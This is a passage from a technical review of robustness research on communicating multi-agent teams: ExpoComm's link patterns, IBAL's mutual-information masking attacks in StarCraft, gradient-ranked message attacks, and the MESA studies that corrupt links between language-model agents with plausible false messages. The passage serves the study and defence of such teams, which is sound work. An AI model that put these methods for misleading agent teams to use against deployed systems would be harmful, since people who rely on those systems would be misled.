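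With eight agents, agent 0 sends to agents 1, 2 and 4. The whole team has $8\times 3=24$ one-way links, compared with 56 if every agent messaged every other. With 16 agents, each has four partners, which makes 64 links instead of 240. (The paper's formula for the number of links, $N\lfloor\log_2(N-1)\rfloor$, gives 16 and 48, but it leaves out one of each agent's partners.)

Paths stay short because any distance around the circle is a sum of different powers of two. For example, a message from agent 0 can reach agent 7 in jumps of 4, 2 and 1. Reaching any agent takes at most three jumps in a team of eight, four in a team of 16, and seven in a team of 100. But each jump takes one time step, so a relayed warning may arrive too late for a car two steps from a collision.

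A version that sends fewer messages has each agent contact only one of its partners per step, in rotation. A team of eight then sends eight messages per step. Information still reaches everyone in three steps, because the number of agents that have it doubles each step, from one to two, four and eight.

The rotating version uses less communication but gives up the spare routes. In the full version, agent 0's news can reach agent 7 by six three-jump routes, since the jumps can come in any order. The rotating version has exactly one route to each agent in every three-step cycle. If agent 0's message to agent 1 is lost in the first step, agents 1, 3, 5 and 7 miss its news until the next cycle.

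ExpoComm also shows why evenness across channels is an imperfect measure of robustness. In the full version with eight agents, every agent sends and receives three messages per step, so no agent is a hub. But 16 of the 28 channels carry one message, four carry two and eight carry none. The standard deviation of these counts is 0.75 times their mean. The ratio was 0.53 for the original T2MAC team in Predator Prey, which also had eight agents, so by this measure ExpoComm looks more concentrated than the team DMAC was meant to improve.

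Li and colleagues tested ExpoComm on 12 tasks with 20 to 100 agents and five training runs for each result. Six of the tasks involve maintaining equipment, with each agent deciding when to inspect or repair one component. The scores show how much better a team did than an expert's fixed rules, in percent:

| Task | Agents | No communication | One random partner per step | ExpoComm, one partner per step | ExpoComm, six or seven partners per step |
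|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent wear | 50 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 28.3 |
| Correlated wear | 50 | 24.8 | 34.6 | 43.8 | 40.0 |
| Wind farm | 50 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| Independent wear | 100 | 12.9 | 21.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Correlated wear | 100 | −40.2 | −65.1 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Wind farm | 100 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 66.2 |

Sending six or seven times as many messages never raised ExpoComm's score by even one point. Many of the other differences are also small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of more than 20 points for correlated wear with 100 agents. But communication clearly helped in the 50-agent version of that task, where an agent can infer something about the other components from the condition of one.

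The extra links might have been useful if some messages had failed to arrive, but Li and colleagues didn't test that. They found that extra links add little when the network is reliable.

ExpoComm's fixed pattern also saves training compute. Li and colleagues excluded any run that needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory, which ruled out CommFormer on all six maintenance tasks. But the pattern ignores differences between agents. If one scout has to warn two particular fighters, the three agents' places in the circle determine how long the warning takes.

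A fixed communication pattern could also reduce the computation DMAC's adversary needs. With 100 agents, ExpoComm uses only 700 of the 4,950 channels, so an adversary that attacked it would need 700 masking agents. DMAC couldn't retrain the team to choose different partners, because the pattern is fixed, but it could train agents to make better use of the channels they have.

### When a spare channel is worth paying for

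A spare channel is worth having if its benefit when a critical channel fails outweighs its cost the rest of the time. Let $p$ be the share of episodes in which the critical channel fails, $G$ the number of points of win rate that the spare saves in those episodes, and $c$ the number of points that the extra traffic costs in all others. The spare is worthwhile if

$$p\,G>(1-p)\,c$$

Suppose the spare raises the win rate by 30 points when the critical channel fails and lowers it by 1 point when it doesn't. The spare then raises the average win rate only if the critical channel fails in more than one episode in 31. If one of a team's 36 channels fails at random in each episode, the critical channel fails in only one episode in 36, so the spare slightly lowers the average win rate. If an adversary finds the critical channel and cuts it in every episode, the spare raises the win rate by 30 points.

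The spare channel must also keep working when the main one fails. Two radio links on the same frequency give little protection against jamming, and two channels that depend on the same scout both fail if the scout is destroyed. If all the agents share a crowded radio channel, the extra messages may delay more important ones, which raises $c$.

Sending two copies of everything is often unnecessary. If information stays useful for several steps and receivers remember their messages, channels can take turns carrying it. SLIM's agents store every message they receive, and this memory helped them find stationary prey sooner except when bandwidth was very low. Taking turns should work for a landmark's position in Cooperative Navigation, because an agent that misses one report can use the next. A warning at a road junction may be useless one step later, so both channels have to carry it at the same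 time.

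## IBAL: cutting interactions chosen by mutual information

DMAC's adversary finds out which channels matter by cutting them and observing the team's reward. IBAL's adversary ignores the reward and instead looks for the places where agents influence each other most. The method comes from *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. It hides teammates from each other, disturbs some of the agents' actions, and trains the team under both disruptions.

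IBAL masks parts of what an agent observes, such as the position and health of a nearby teammate. The agents in these experiments send no messages, so the experiments can test whether training under well-chosen cuts makes a team robust, but not whether agents would learn to spread their messages across channels.

### Mutual information as a measure of influence

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

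$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(X\mid Z)-H(X\mid Y,Z),\qquad H(X)=\mathbb{E}[-\log p(X)]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $Z$ is whatever one already knows. If a teammate advances or retreats with equal probability, the uncertainty about its action is 1 bit. An observed number that always reveals the action carries 1 bit of information about it. A number that indicates the right action 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one unrelated to the action carries none.

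Lee and colleagues split the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and measure how much the actions of $G_2$ influence $G_1$:

$$I(o_{t+1}^{G_1},a_t^{G_1};a_t^{G_2}\mid\tau_t)=I(o_{t+1}^{G_1};a_t^{G_2}\mid a_t^{G_1},\tau_t)+I(a_t^{G_1};a_t^{G_2}\mid\tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the agents' history. The first term on the right measures how much the next observations of $G_1$ depend on $G_2$'s actions. The second measures how much the two groups' actions depend on each other. IBAL attacks the first by masking observations and the second by changing actions.

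### Hiding one group from the other

At the start of each training episode, IBAL draws a group size between 0 and a maximum $K$, which is at most half the team, and picks that many agents at random for $G_1$. It then sets $L$ numbers in each of their observations to zero. These are the numbers with the highest total mutual information with the actions of $G_2$:

$$D^{i}=\arg\max_{|D|=L}\;\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{j\in G_2}I(o^i_{d,t+1};a^j_t\mid a^i_t,\tau_t)$$

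In practice, IBAL masks both groups' observations, so neither can see the other.

IBAL estimates the scores with a network that predicts an agent's next observation from the history, the agent's own action and one teammate's action. It then replaces the teammate's real action with one from another sample. If this makes the real next observation much less likely under the network, the teammate's action had a large influence. IBAL averages these scores over a batch of experience and updates them periodically, so it can add them up for any split without estimating them again.

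On the StarCraft map 8m, which has eight marines on each side, an observation consists of 80 numbers. An agent separated from all seven teammates loses 35 of these numbers, five per teammate. In an example that Lee and colleagues plot, the high-scoring numbers were those describing the hidden teammates. This result is a good check on the method, but a designer who knows how StarCraft arranges its observations could have masked the same numbers by hand. The scores should be more useful for learned messages, whose contents have no documented layout.

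IBAL's masking is random in one respect and targeted in another: chance decides which teammates an agent loses sight of, and mutual information decides what to hide so that they disappear. On 1c3s5z, the nine-agent map from the DMAC experiments, $K$ is 4. The share of episodes in which two given agents are in different groups is

$$\frac15\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{k(9-k)}{36}=\frac13$$

IBAL separates an agent from two given teammates at once in one in six episodes. Message-Dropout at a rate of 20% removes two given senders together in only 4% of samples, and it chooses which senders to drop anew for each sample. IBAL keeps the same agents apart for the whole episode, so the team practices coping with a long separation.

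### Changing actions and raising the pressure

The second part of the attack replaces the actions of agents in $G_1$. For each available action, a network predicts what $G_2$ will do with and without knowledge of that action, and IBAL picks the action that changes the prediction least. I2C makes a similar comparison of two distributions, but uses it to choose whom an agent should contact. On the 8m map, the attack made marines retreat instead of advancing to fire. On MMM, it made a flying medical unit move away from the soldiers it should have been healing.

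The measure used here has a theoretical problem. Each agent chooses its action from its own history alone, so if $\tau_t$ contains every agent's history, one group's actions give no further information about the other's, and the second term in the formula is exactly zero. The estimate can still differ from zero because the network summarises histories imperfectly and learns from data gathered while the team's policy was changing. The retreating marines show that the procedure finds disruptive actions, but the formula doesn't fully explain why.

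IBAL applies the action attack with a probability drawn between $1/K$ and an upper limit. Whenever the team's average success rate is at least 80%, the upper limit rises by a factor of 1.1, until it reaches 100%. A limit that starts at 25% takes 15 increases to reach 100%. This schedule only has an effect on the three larger maps, where $K$ is 4. On the three smaller ones, $K$ is 1, so the probability is 100% from the start. The strength of the masking doesn't increase on any map.

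Lee and colleagues prove that a team under a given attack has the same expected reward as an undisturbed team in a suitably altered environment, so they can train the team with QMIX in the usual way. The proof assumes a fixed attack, but IBAL's scores and probabilities change during training, so it doesn't guarantee that training will converge to a good policy.

### Results on six StarCraft maps

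The main experiments cover six maps with three to ten agents, and each result is an average over five random seeds. Every team starts from a QMIX team with 1 million steps of ordinary training, then trains for 10 million more. Because all the teams train equally long, extra training can't explain IBAL's advantage, though it might explain part of DMAC's.

Lee and colleagues compare IBAL with ordinary QMIX and seven methods meant to make teams robust. The best of the seven is WALL, which trains against the "Wolfpack" attack that disturbs one agent's actions and then targets other teammates, such as those whose behaviour changes most in response. The last two columns below show win rates averaged over four conditions that neither WALL nor IBAL trained for specifically: no attack, random disturbances, gradient-based noise in the observations, and a learned attack on actions called EGA.

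| Map | Agents | QMIX, IBAL's attack | WALL, IBAL's attack | IBAL, its own attack | WALL, four other conditions | IBAL, four other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 84.3% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 6.2% | 26.2% | 91.7% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| 2s3z | 5 | 3.1% | 13.5% | 78.7% | 91.2% | 93.1% |
| 8m | 8 | 7.3% | 13.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% | 96.8% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 91.3% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
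| MMM | 10 | 0.0% | 13.5% | 88.7% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

IBAL's large lead in the published averages comes mostly from the results under its own attack. On 1c3s5z, IBAL averages 96.4% over all six conditions, while WALL averages 83.4%. Without IBAL's attack, the averages are 97.5% and 96.3%. In the four neutral conditions, IBAL leads on every map, but its lead is less than 1 point on two maps and reaches nearly 9 points only on 3m.

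Training against IBAL's attack seems to prepare a team for more than that attack. Under the Wolfpack attack on MMM, ordinary QMIX won 29.5% of its battles, the IBAL team 84.4% and the WALL team 95.6%. WALL, which was trained against Wolfpack, did better than IBAL under that attack on four of the six maps, but IBAL got most of the benefit without that training. WALL's training helped little against IBAL's attack, as the table shows.

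The tests with missing teammates give the largest differences. They disable randomly chosen units, which stand still for the whole battle:

| Map | Units disabled | QMIX | Best of the other seven | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 25.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 5.2% | 55.4% | 93.5% |
| 2s3z | 1 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 81.7% |
| 8m | 1 | 13.3% | 25.4% | 87.0% |
| 1c3s5z | 1 | 80.8% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
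| 1c3s5z | 2 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
| MMM | 1 | 51.0% | 81.2% | 92.7% |
| MMM | 2 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% |

An IBAL team experiences something close to losing a unit during training, when the action attack regularly drives a unit out of the fight while the masks hide it. Lee and colleagues also chose settings such as $L$ from experiments on 2s3z and 8m with one unit disabled, so the results on those two maps aren't a fully independent test. But tuning is unlikely to account for a gap of 60 or 70 points, and IBAL also leads on maps they didn't use for those experiments.

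Some of IBAL's gain has little to do with interaction. When every unit on 8m started with 10% less health, QMIX won 54.3% of games and IBAL won 92.3%, even though all teammates were present and visible. The IBAL team seems to have become generally better at fighting from a weak position. Any comparable method, including DMAC, could show similar gains without changing how much its agents depend on each other.

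The 1c3s5z figures are also relevant to the DMAC results. With one unit missing and no messages, ordinary QMIX won 80.8% of its battles, about the same share as the T2MAC team won with all nine units and its messages intact (81.2%). The two results aren't strictly comparable, but they add to the doubt about whether messages help much on that map.

Lee and colleagues also tested IBAL on SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft challenge that varies the units and their starting positions. IBAL had the highest undisturbed win rate in all three scenarios. With five Protoss units it won 77.2%, compared with 54.7% for QMIX, although QMIX's result varied by 20.8 points between runs. IBAL's benefit doesn't depend on QMIX. With MAPPO, a learning method that doesn't combine separate values as QMIX does, IBAL raised the win rate under its own attack on 2s3z from 11.3% to 95.3%.

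### Random masks, chosen masks and noise

Unlike DMAC's published tests, the IBAL experiments compare chosen masks with random ones. On 8m with one unit disabled, Lee and colleagues replaced the chosen masks with an equal number of random ones. Agents trained with random masks were still more robust than those trained with ordinary QMIX, but less robust than those trained with masks chosen by mutual information. The paper shows this result only in a graph.

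A calculation helps explain the difference. An agent on 8m that loses 35 of its 80 numbers at random loses, on average, about 15 of the 35 that describe its teammates. The other 20 or so describe enemies or the agent itself. All five numbers for a given teammate disappear together in only 1.4% of draws. Random masking therefore tends to remove some of the information about each unit, but almost never everything about a teammate. The test with a disabled unit is more like losing everything about a teammate.

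This comparison is the most direct evidence so far that the choice of what an adversary cuts matters, because both versions make the same number of cuts. It covers only one map, though, and both versions included the action attack. Removing either the action attack or the masking caused a substantial drop in performance. A further comparison could use a fixed rule to mask everything that describes the other group. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from hiding whole teammates, and mutual information would only be one way to find which numbers to mask.

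Lee and colleagues also kept the choice of numbers the same and varied what happened to them. The variants either set the numbers to zero, added Gaussian noise, or shifted them by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves each number in the direction that most lowers the agent's estimated value. These are the win rates, with standard deviations:

| Disturbance in training | 8m | MMM |
|---|---|---|
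| Zeros | 88.4% ± 3.3 | 88.7% ± 7.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 78.1% ± 13.3 | 71.9% ± 22.1 |
| Gradient-based noise | 38.5% ± 7.4 | 77.6% ± 3.6 |

The paper describes this as a test with one unit disabled. But its appendix gives IBAL win rates of 87.0% and 92.7% in that test, whereas 88.4% and 88.7% are IBAL's win rates under its own attack. If the test was mislabeled and used that attack, training with zeros had an advantage, because the test also set numbers to zero. The comparison would then show again that teams cope best with the kind of disturbance they trained with.

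Lee and colleagues' explanation is that noise leaves some information about teammates in place. A simple case supports this. If a teammate's position and the noise are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1, the agent still receives $\tfrac12\log_2(1+0.25/0.01)\approx 2.4$ bits about the position. That is enough to tell about five positions apart, so the agent can keep relying on its teammate, whereas zeros give it no information about the position. This argument favours masking over corruption for training agents to do without a source, but it doesn't explain why gradient-based noise did so much worse than Gaussian noise on 8m and somewhat better on MMM.

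### When the adversary is too strong

IBAL's settings all work best at intermediate values. With no agents in $G_1$, training is the same as ordinary QMIX. Larger groups generally make the team more robust, but on 2s3z, which has five agents, a maximum group size of one worked best, and larger groups made it harder to learn a good policy. On 8m, groups of up to four caused no problems.

The number of masked features follows the same pattern. Masking too few leaves the other group partly visible, and masking too many hides information the agent needs to fight at all. Masking eight numbers per hidden teammate worked best on 2s3z, and five worked best on 8m. Setting the minimum probability for the action attack too low slowed the gain in robustness, and setting it too high disrupted learning.

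If the same pattern holds in DMAC, an adversary with too low a weight on masks would leave the team with nothing to learn from, and one with too high a weight would rarely cut anything. Increasing the strength gradually, as IBAL does, is one way to avoid having to find the right strength at the start, at least for larger teams.

### Choosing by influence or by reward

Choosing cuts by influence can give different results from choosing them by reward. If two features reveal the same teammate's move, both have high scores, so IBAL masks both if its limit allows. Ma and colleagues' adversary, which chooses by reward, can miss such a pair. It may therefore stop cutting once the team has two routes for everything important, while IBAL keeps separating agents however well the team copes.

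On the other hand, an influential teammate isn't necessarily useful. A zealot running back and forth in front of a stalker changes what the stalker sees at every step, and IBAL would use up masks on the zealot even if the stalker's best action never depended on it. An adversary that learns from reward would not mask the zealot.

IBAL can also miss an agent whose messages are vital to the team. The mutual information between an observation and an action can't exceed the uncertainty about the action. If a scout always stands still on a hill, its action is never uncertain, so its score is zero even if the whole team depends on its reports. An attack on messages would have to score a message's content, or how much it changes the receiver's action, as well as the sender's action.

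Another weakness of IBAL is that it averages its observation scores over a batch, so a feature that matters for only two steps in a long battle gets a low score. DMAC chooses its cuts again at every step, so it could in principle time them to those two steps.

Scoring each feature and teammate separately can also hide effects that appear only in combination. For example, a feature might show whether exactly one of two teammates has fired, when each fires half the time. Knowing what either teammate did doesn't make the feature's value any less uncertain, so both scores are zero, even though the two actions together determine it. Lee and colleagues overlook this possibility in their proof that the separate scores limit the total influence, apart from a small remainder. They assume that knowing a third agent's action can never increase the mutual information between the other two quantities,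 which isn't true in general. They found the remainder to be close to zero, but checked only maps with three agents.

Averaged over four maps, IBAL took 18% longer to train than QMIX (55 hours and 42 minutes compared with 47 hours and 19 minutes). But WALL and ATLA, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, both took more than 100 hours. Mutual information can also improve robustness without simulated attacks. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (Li and colleagues, 2025) includes it in the team's training objective and trains in ordinary conditions. This avoids having to choose an adversary, but it gives the team no practice at working without a teammate.

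A simple version of IBAL for communicating teams could split the team into two groups at random at the start of each episode and cut every channel between them. With nine agents and up to four in the smaller group, this would cut 0, 8, 14, 18 or 20 of the 36 channels, and 12 on average. It would need no masking agents, critic or estimates of mutual information, and it would regularly remove whole sets of channels that can replace each other. T2MAC retrained this way would be a demanding baseline for DMAC, because DMAC's learned adversary would have to beat a random rule that can cut the channel between any two agents.

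## Gradient ranking and MESA: how unequal channels are under attack

DMAC is worth its cost only if a few channels matter far more than the rest. Ma and colleagues put a test of how accurately their adversary identifies critical channels in the online appendix, and their main text doesn't compare the damage from cutting those channels with the damage from cutting others. Two studies from 2026 measure such differences by altering messages. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, rank the messages that a trained agent receives, and Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, corrupt each link in teams of language-model agents. (This is Kunyang Li, not the Li of the ExpoComm paper.)

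### Ranking messages by gradient

In the attack that Standen and colleagues designed, the attacker has full knowledge of the agents' networks, picks one agent and slightly alters some of the messages it receives. A loss $L$ measures how strongly the agent leans towards or away from particular actions. The attacker scores each teammate $j$ by how much small changes in its message would change this loss:

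$$P_j=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j,k}}\right|$$

Here $m_{j,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the message from $j$. The attacker alters the messages with the highest scores and uses the same scores to decide which agent to attack and at which steps. Unlike DMAC's adversary, this attacker needs no training.

The table shows average rewards when the attacker targets ranked messages and when it targets randomly chosen ones. In both cases, agents share their observations and the attacker attacks at about three quarters of the steps. Both attacks use the "weighted" loss, which pushes the agent towards each action in proportion to how far the agent's rating of that action falls below its highest rating.

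| Task | Agents | No attack | Random messages | Ranked messages | Extra damage from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3 | 1.56 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 8% |
| Predator Prey, orthogonal moves | 3 | 42.4 | 34.5 | 31.5 | 38% |
| Predator Prey, diagonal moves too | 3 | 35.6 | 20.8 | 17.1 | 25% |
| Traffic Junction, small | up to 5 | −1.33 | −17.31 | −18.09 | 5% |
| Traffic Junction, large | up to 20 | −28.2 | −201.2 | −190.4 | −6% |

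Ranking usually helps the attacker, but often only slightly. Standen and colleagues report that its impact was similar to or greater than that of random choice in 29 of 30 scenarios, where "similar" includes every case in which their statistical test found no difference.

The teams are too small for this comparison to show whether importance concentrates on a small share of channels. A predator in a team of three receives messages from only two teammates. If the attacker alters one message per step, a random choice picks the higher-ranked one half the time, so the gap between the ranked and random attacks is about half the gap between the two messages' effects. Both messages matter, though unequally: in the diagonal version, the team loses 18.5 points when the attacker always alters the higher-ranked message and would lose about 11.1 if the attacker always altered the other.

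The large Traffic Junction is a better test because a car can have up to 19 teammates. If only a few messages mattered, a random choice would usually miss them. But choosing at random did slightly more damage than ranking in five of the six comparisons that used the weighted loss or a similar one aimed at the agent's worst action. The ranked attacks changed the car's decision in 99% of the attacked steps, and the random ones were presumably almost as successful. When nearly any altered message can turn "stop" into "go", the attacker's choice doesn't matter. These results show how easily false content misleads the cars, but they don't measure how much a missing message would affect them.

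Timing and the choice of victim probably mattered much more than the choice of message. With the usual "untargeted" loss, which only pushes the agent away from its current choice, the large Traffic Junction team's reward stayed at about −31 whether or not the attacker ranked the messages. The formulas suggest that this is because the untargeted attack selects cars that are nearly indifferent between stopping and going, for which the wrong choice does little harm, while the weighted attack selects cars with a strong preference. If a car has two actions and gives its preferred one probability $p$, the gradient of the untargeted loss is proportional to $1-p$ and that of the weighted loss to $p$.

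DMAC's adversary also makes a new choice of cuts at every step. If it does more damage than random cuts, some of the extra damage may come from when it cuts rather than which channels it cuts. A fair comparison would cut random channels at the same steps the adversary chose.

A gradient is also an imperfect guide to what would happen if a message disappeared. Suppose an agent's preference for braking is $5\tanh(3m)+n$, where $m=1$ and $n=0.5$ are two one-number messages. Near these values, a small change in $n$ affects the preference almost seven times as much as an equal change in $m$, so the ranking puts $n$ first. But replacing $m$ with zero lowers the preference by 5.0, compared with 0.5 for $n$. The gradient for $m$ is small because the tanh curve is nearly flat at $m=1$. Cutting each channel and observing the result, as DMAC's adversary does, would show that $m$ matters more.

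### Discrete messages and attacks that helped

Standen and colleagues ran the same attacks on RIAL (Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning), in which agents learn to choose each message from a set of four. RIAL was much harder to disturb. At the highest attack rate, the ranked attack with the weighted loss lowered its reward only from 35.5 to 32.9 in diagonal Predator Prey and from −1.85 to −2.08 in the small Traffic Junction. In the large Traffic Junction, it changed at most 2% of the decisions it targeted. Ranking still made the attack stronger in one case. With the loss aimed at the agent's worst action, the ranked attack lowered the diagonal Predator Prey reward to 29.7, a drop about three times as large as the drop to 33.7 caused by random messages.

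Part of RIAL's advantage may come from the limit on the attack, which can move a message by a distance of at most 1. A RIAL message is a pair of numbers, each 1 or −1, so valid messages are at least 2 apart and the attacker can't turn one into another. Masking is also outside the limit, because replacing (1, 1) with zeros moves the message by $\sqrt2\approx 1.41$. RIAL's results therefore don't show that it would cope with lost channels.

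Some attacks improved the team's performance. In the navigation task, disturbing the observation-sharing team at about a quarter of the steps raised its reward from 1.56 to about 2.0. Standen and colleagues attribute this to local optima, since a team already acting optimally couldn't gain from having its decisions changed. This makes it more plausible that trained teams get stuck, which Ma and colleagues suggest as an explanation for concentrated communication, but it doesn't show that a better policy would spread messages more evenly.

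### MESA: corrupting one link at a time

Li and colleagues study teams of five or six language-model agents that exchange text over fixed one-way links. They first run each task undisturbed. Then they replace the messages on one link at a time with relevant but false ones and let the rest of the team run as usual. The attack success rate is the share of tasks that the team originally got right and gets wrong under attack.

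The main comparison covers chain, ring, hub, hierarchy, hybrid and mesh layouts. In a mesh, every agent messages every other. In a customer-service task where agents decide whether to approve refunds, exchanges and repairs, the average success rate per link was about 35% in the chain and 10% in the mesh. In a debate task, the rate was only about 7%.

Much of the difference between tasks comes from how information is divided among the agents. In customer service, one agent sees the order records and another sees the store's policy, so a supervisor who receives a false record may have nothing to check it against. The debating agents all see the question and can work out the answer again. A third task, writing short programs, is similar because every agent sees the full specification.

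Links within the same customer-service team also differed, with the most vulnerable 20% accounting for 59% of the successful attacks. This figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same results to pick the top links and to calculate their share. With only 20 cases to test each link on, some links look worse than others by chance. Even if all 20 links in a mesh had the same true attack success rate of 10%, the four with the most successes would account for nearly 40% of the total.

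MESA avoids this problem by ranking links without using any attack results. It combines six measures of a link's position in the layout with two experiments on undisturbed tasks, one that removes the link and one that replaces its messages with uninformative filler. Li and colleagues computed the ranking on half the cases and tested it on the other half, leaving out the mesh. The top 20% of links accounted for 42.9% of successful attacks, compared with 22.0% for links picked at random. The true share for the most vulnerable fifth of links is probably between 43% and 59%. That is a substantial imbalance, though about half the successful attacks came through the other links.

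The six measures of position in the layout covered only 24.9% of successful attacks on their own, barely more than random choice. Adding the experiment that removed links raised coverage by 14.3 percentage points, and adding the one that replaced messages with filler raised it by 19.4. This is good evidence that a map of who talks to whom isn't enough to find the critical channels.

In the customer-service teams, the links whose masking hurt the team most tended to be the ones where false content did the most harm. Masking and corruption can therefore expose the same weak points, at least where agents hold different information. This bears on DMAC's tests, which used false messages instead of cut channels.

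The ranking also helped the attacker when corrupting several links at once. Across all the layouts and models, attacks on the two top-ranked links succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 35% for two random links. Attacks on the two lowest-ranked links still succeeded 26% of the time.

Protecting only the top-ranked links left teams vulnerable to an attacker that adapted to the defense. In chain, ring and hub layouts, Li and colleagues protected two links and let the attacker corrupt three. An attacker that followed the ranking succeeded 9% of the time, because it wasted most of its effort on protected links. An attacker that knew which links were protected targeted the next-ranked ones and succeeded 58% of the time. Choosing the two protected links at random from the top four reduced that success rate to 48%. Retraining a DMAC team against a frozen adversary carries the same risk.

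### Why more links can help or hurt

A dense layout gives a receiver more chances to detect a false message. In a mesh of five agents, each receives messages from four others, so three uncorrupted messages remain if one link is corrupted, whereas each agent in a chain receives messages only from the one before it. But the extra links do harm when the sender itself is wrong, because its mistake reaches all four teammates at once.

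Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this second case in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They took 500 questions that a team of six agents had answered correctly, instructed one agent to give a wrong answer, and removed links step by step until the fully connected team became a chain. The wrong agent's measured effect on the final answer was up to 19% smaller in the chain than in the fully connected team.

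Their measure probably understates the difference, because it divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. If we undo that division and assume every agent had the same effect, the team's answer turned wrong more than twice as often in the full layout as in the chain. Dense links also spread correct information better. When Shen and colleagues gave one agent the right answer to a question the team had got wrong, its effect was 10.5% larger in the full layout. Teams with a moderate number of links were the most accurate overall.

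In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) also disturbed whole agents and found the reverse. Their teams of five agents made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. With Qwen3-8B, one of the models, replacing either of the first two answers in a chain with a biased one changed the next agent's decision in 25% to 32% of cases. In the fully connected team, biasing four of the five agents changed only about 12% of later decisions.

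The two experiments differ in how long the error lasts and how the team decides. Chataigner and colleagues replaced an agent's answer for a single round, after which it answered normally. In their dense layouts, every agent decided on its own before hearing from the others, and a majority vote settled the outcome. Shen and colleagues changed the agent's instructions, so it presumably stayed wrong throughout. Dense links seem to help a team outvote a brief error, but they also give a persistent error more routes to spread. A wider spread of messages in DMAC should therefore protect better against a corrupted channel than against a teammate that keeps sending false reports.

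Neither study removed links to find out which ones a team needs, but *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* comes closer to doing so.

This 2026 paper reports that most random masks of links lowered accuracy on tests of both general knowledge and programming, while a few preserved or slightly improved it. It can still be true that only a few channels matter, because a mask that removes several links is likely to include a critical one. If 4 of 20 links were critical, a mask that removed 5 at random would have a 72% chance of removing at least one of them.

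### From language models to trained policies

Results on language-model teams are only weak evidence about trained communication policies. In the MESA experiments, a designer chose the links and the agents had no joint training, so the imbalance between channels came from the layout and from which agents held which information, not from learning whom to message. Agents trained by reinforcement learning could increase this imbalance by favouring certain partners, or reduce it by switching partners when a channel fails.

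The agents also handle false messages differently. A language model can compare a claim with other text and reject it without having practised in that team. A car's controller receives a list of numbers whose meaning it learned together with the senders, and it may never have learned what to do when two lists disagree. Extra links could therefore help language models correct errors but do little for a trained team that hasn't practised with conflicting messages. The tasks also differ, because a wrong move in StarCraft affects the rest of the game, while a customer-service case ends in one decision.

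There is some evidence of inequality in trained teams, but it is about agents rather than channels. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for the group of agents whose takeover would do the most damage. Their method beat other ways of picking the group in 17 of 18 tasks, which would be unlikely if all agents mattered equally, although some of the tasks used a rule-based system. But their attacker controls what the chosen agents do, so an agent may be critical because of its actions and not its messages.

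MESA's test of every link would be easy to apply to the teams in the DMAC experiments. Cutting each of T2MAC's 36 StarCraft channels in turn for 500 episodes would take 18,000 episodes and measure each win rate with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Using half the episodes to rank the channels and the other half to measure the damage would keep random variation from inflating the differences. Comparing the damage with how often the team uses each channel would show whether the most used channels are also the most critical.
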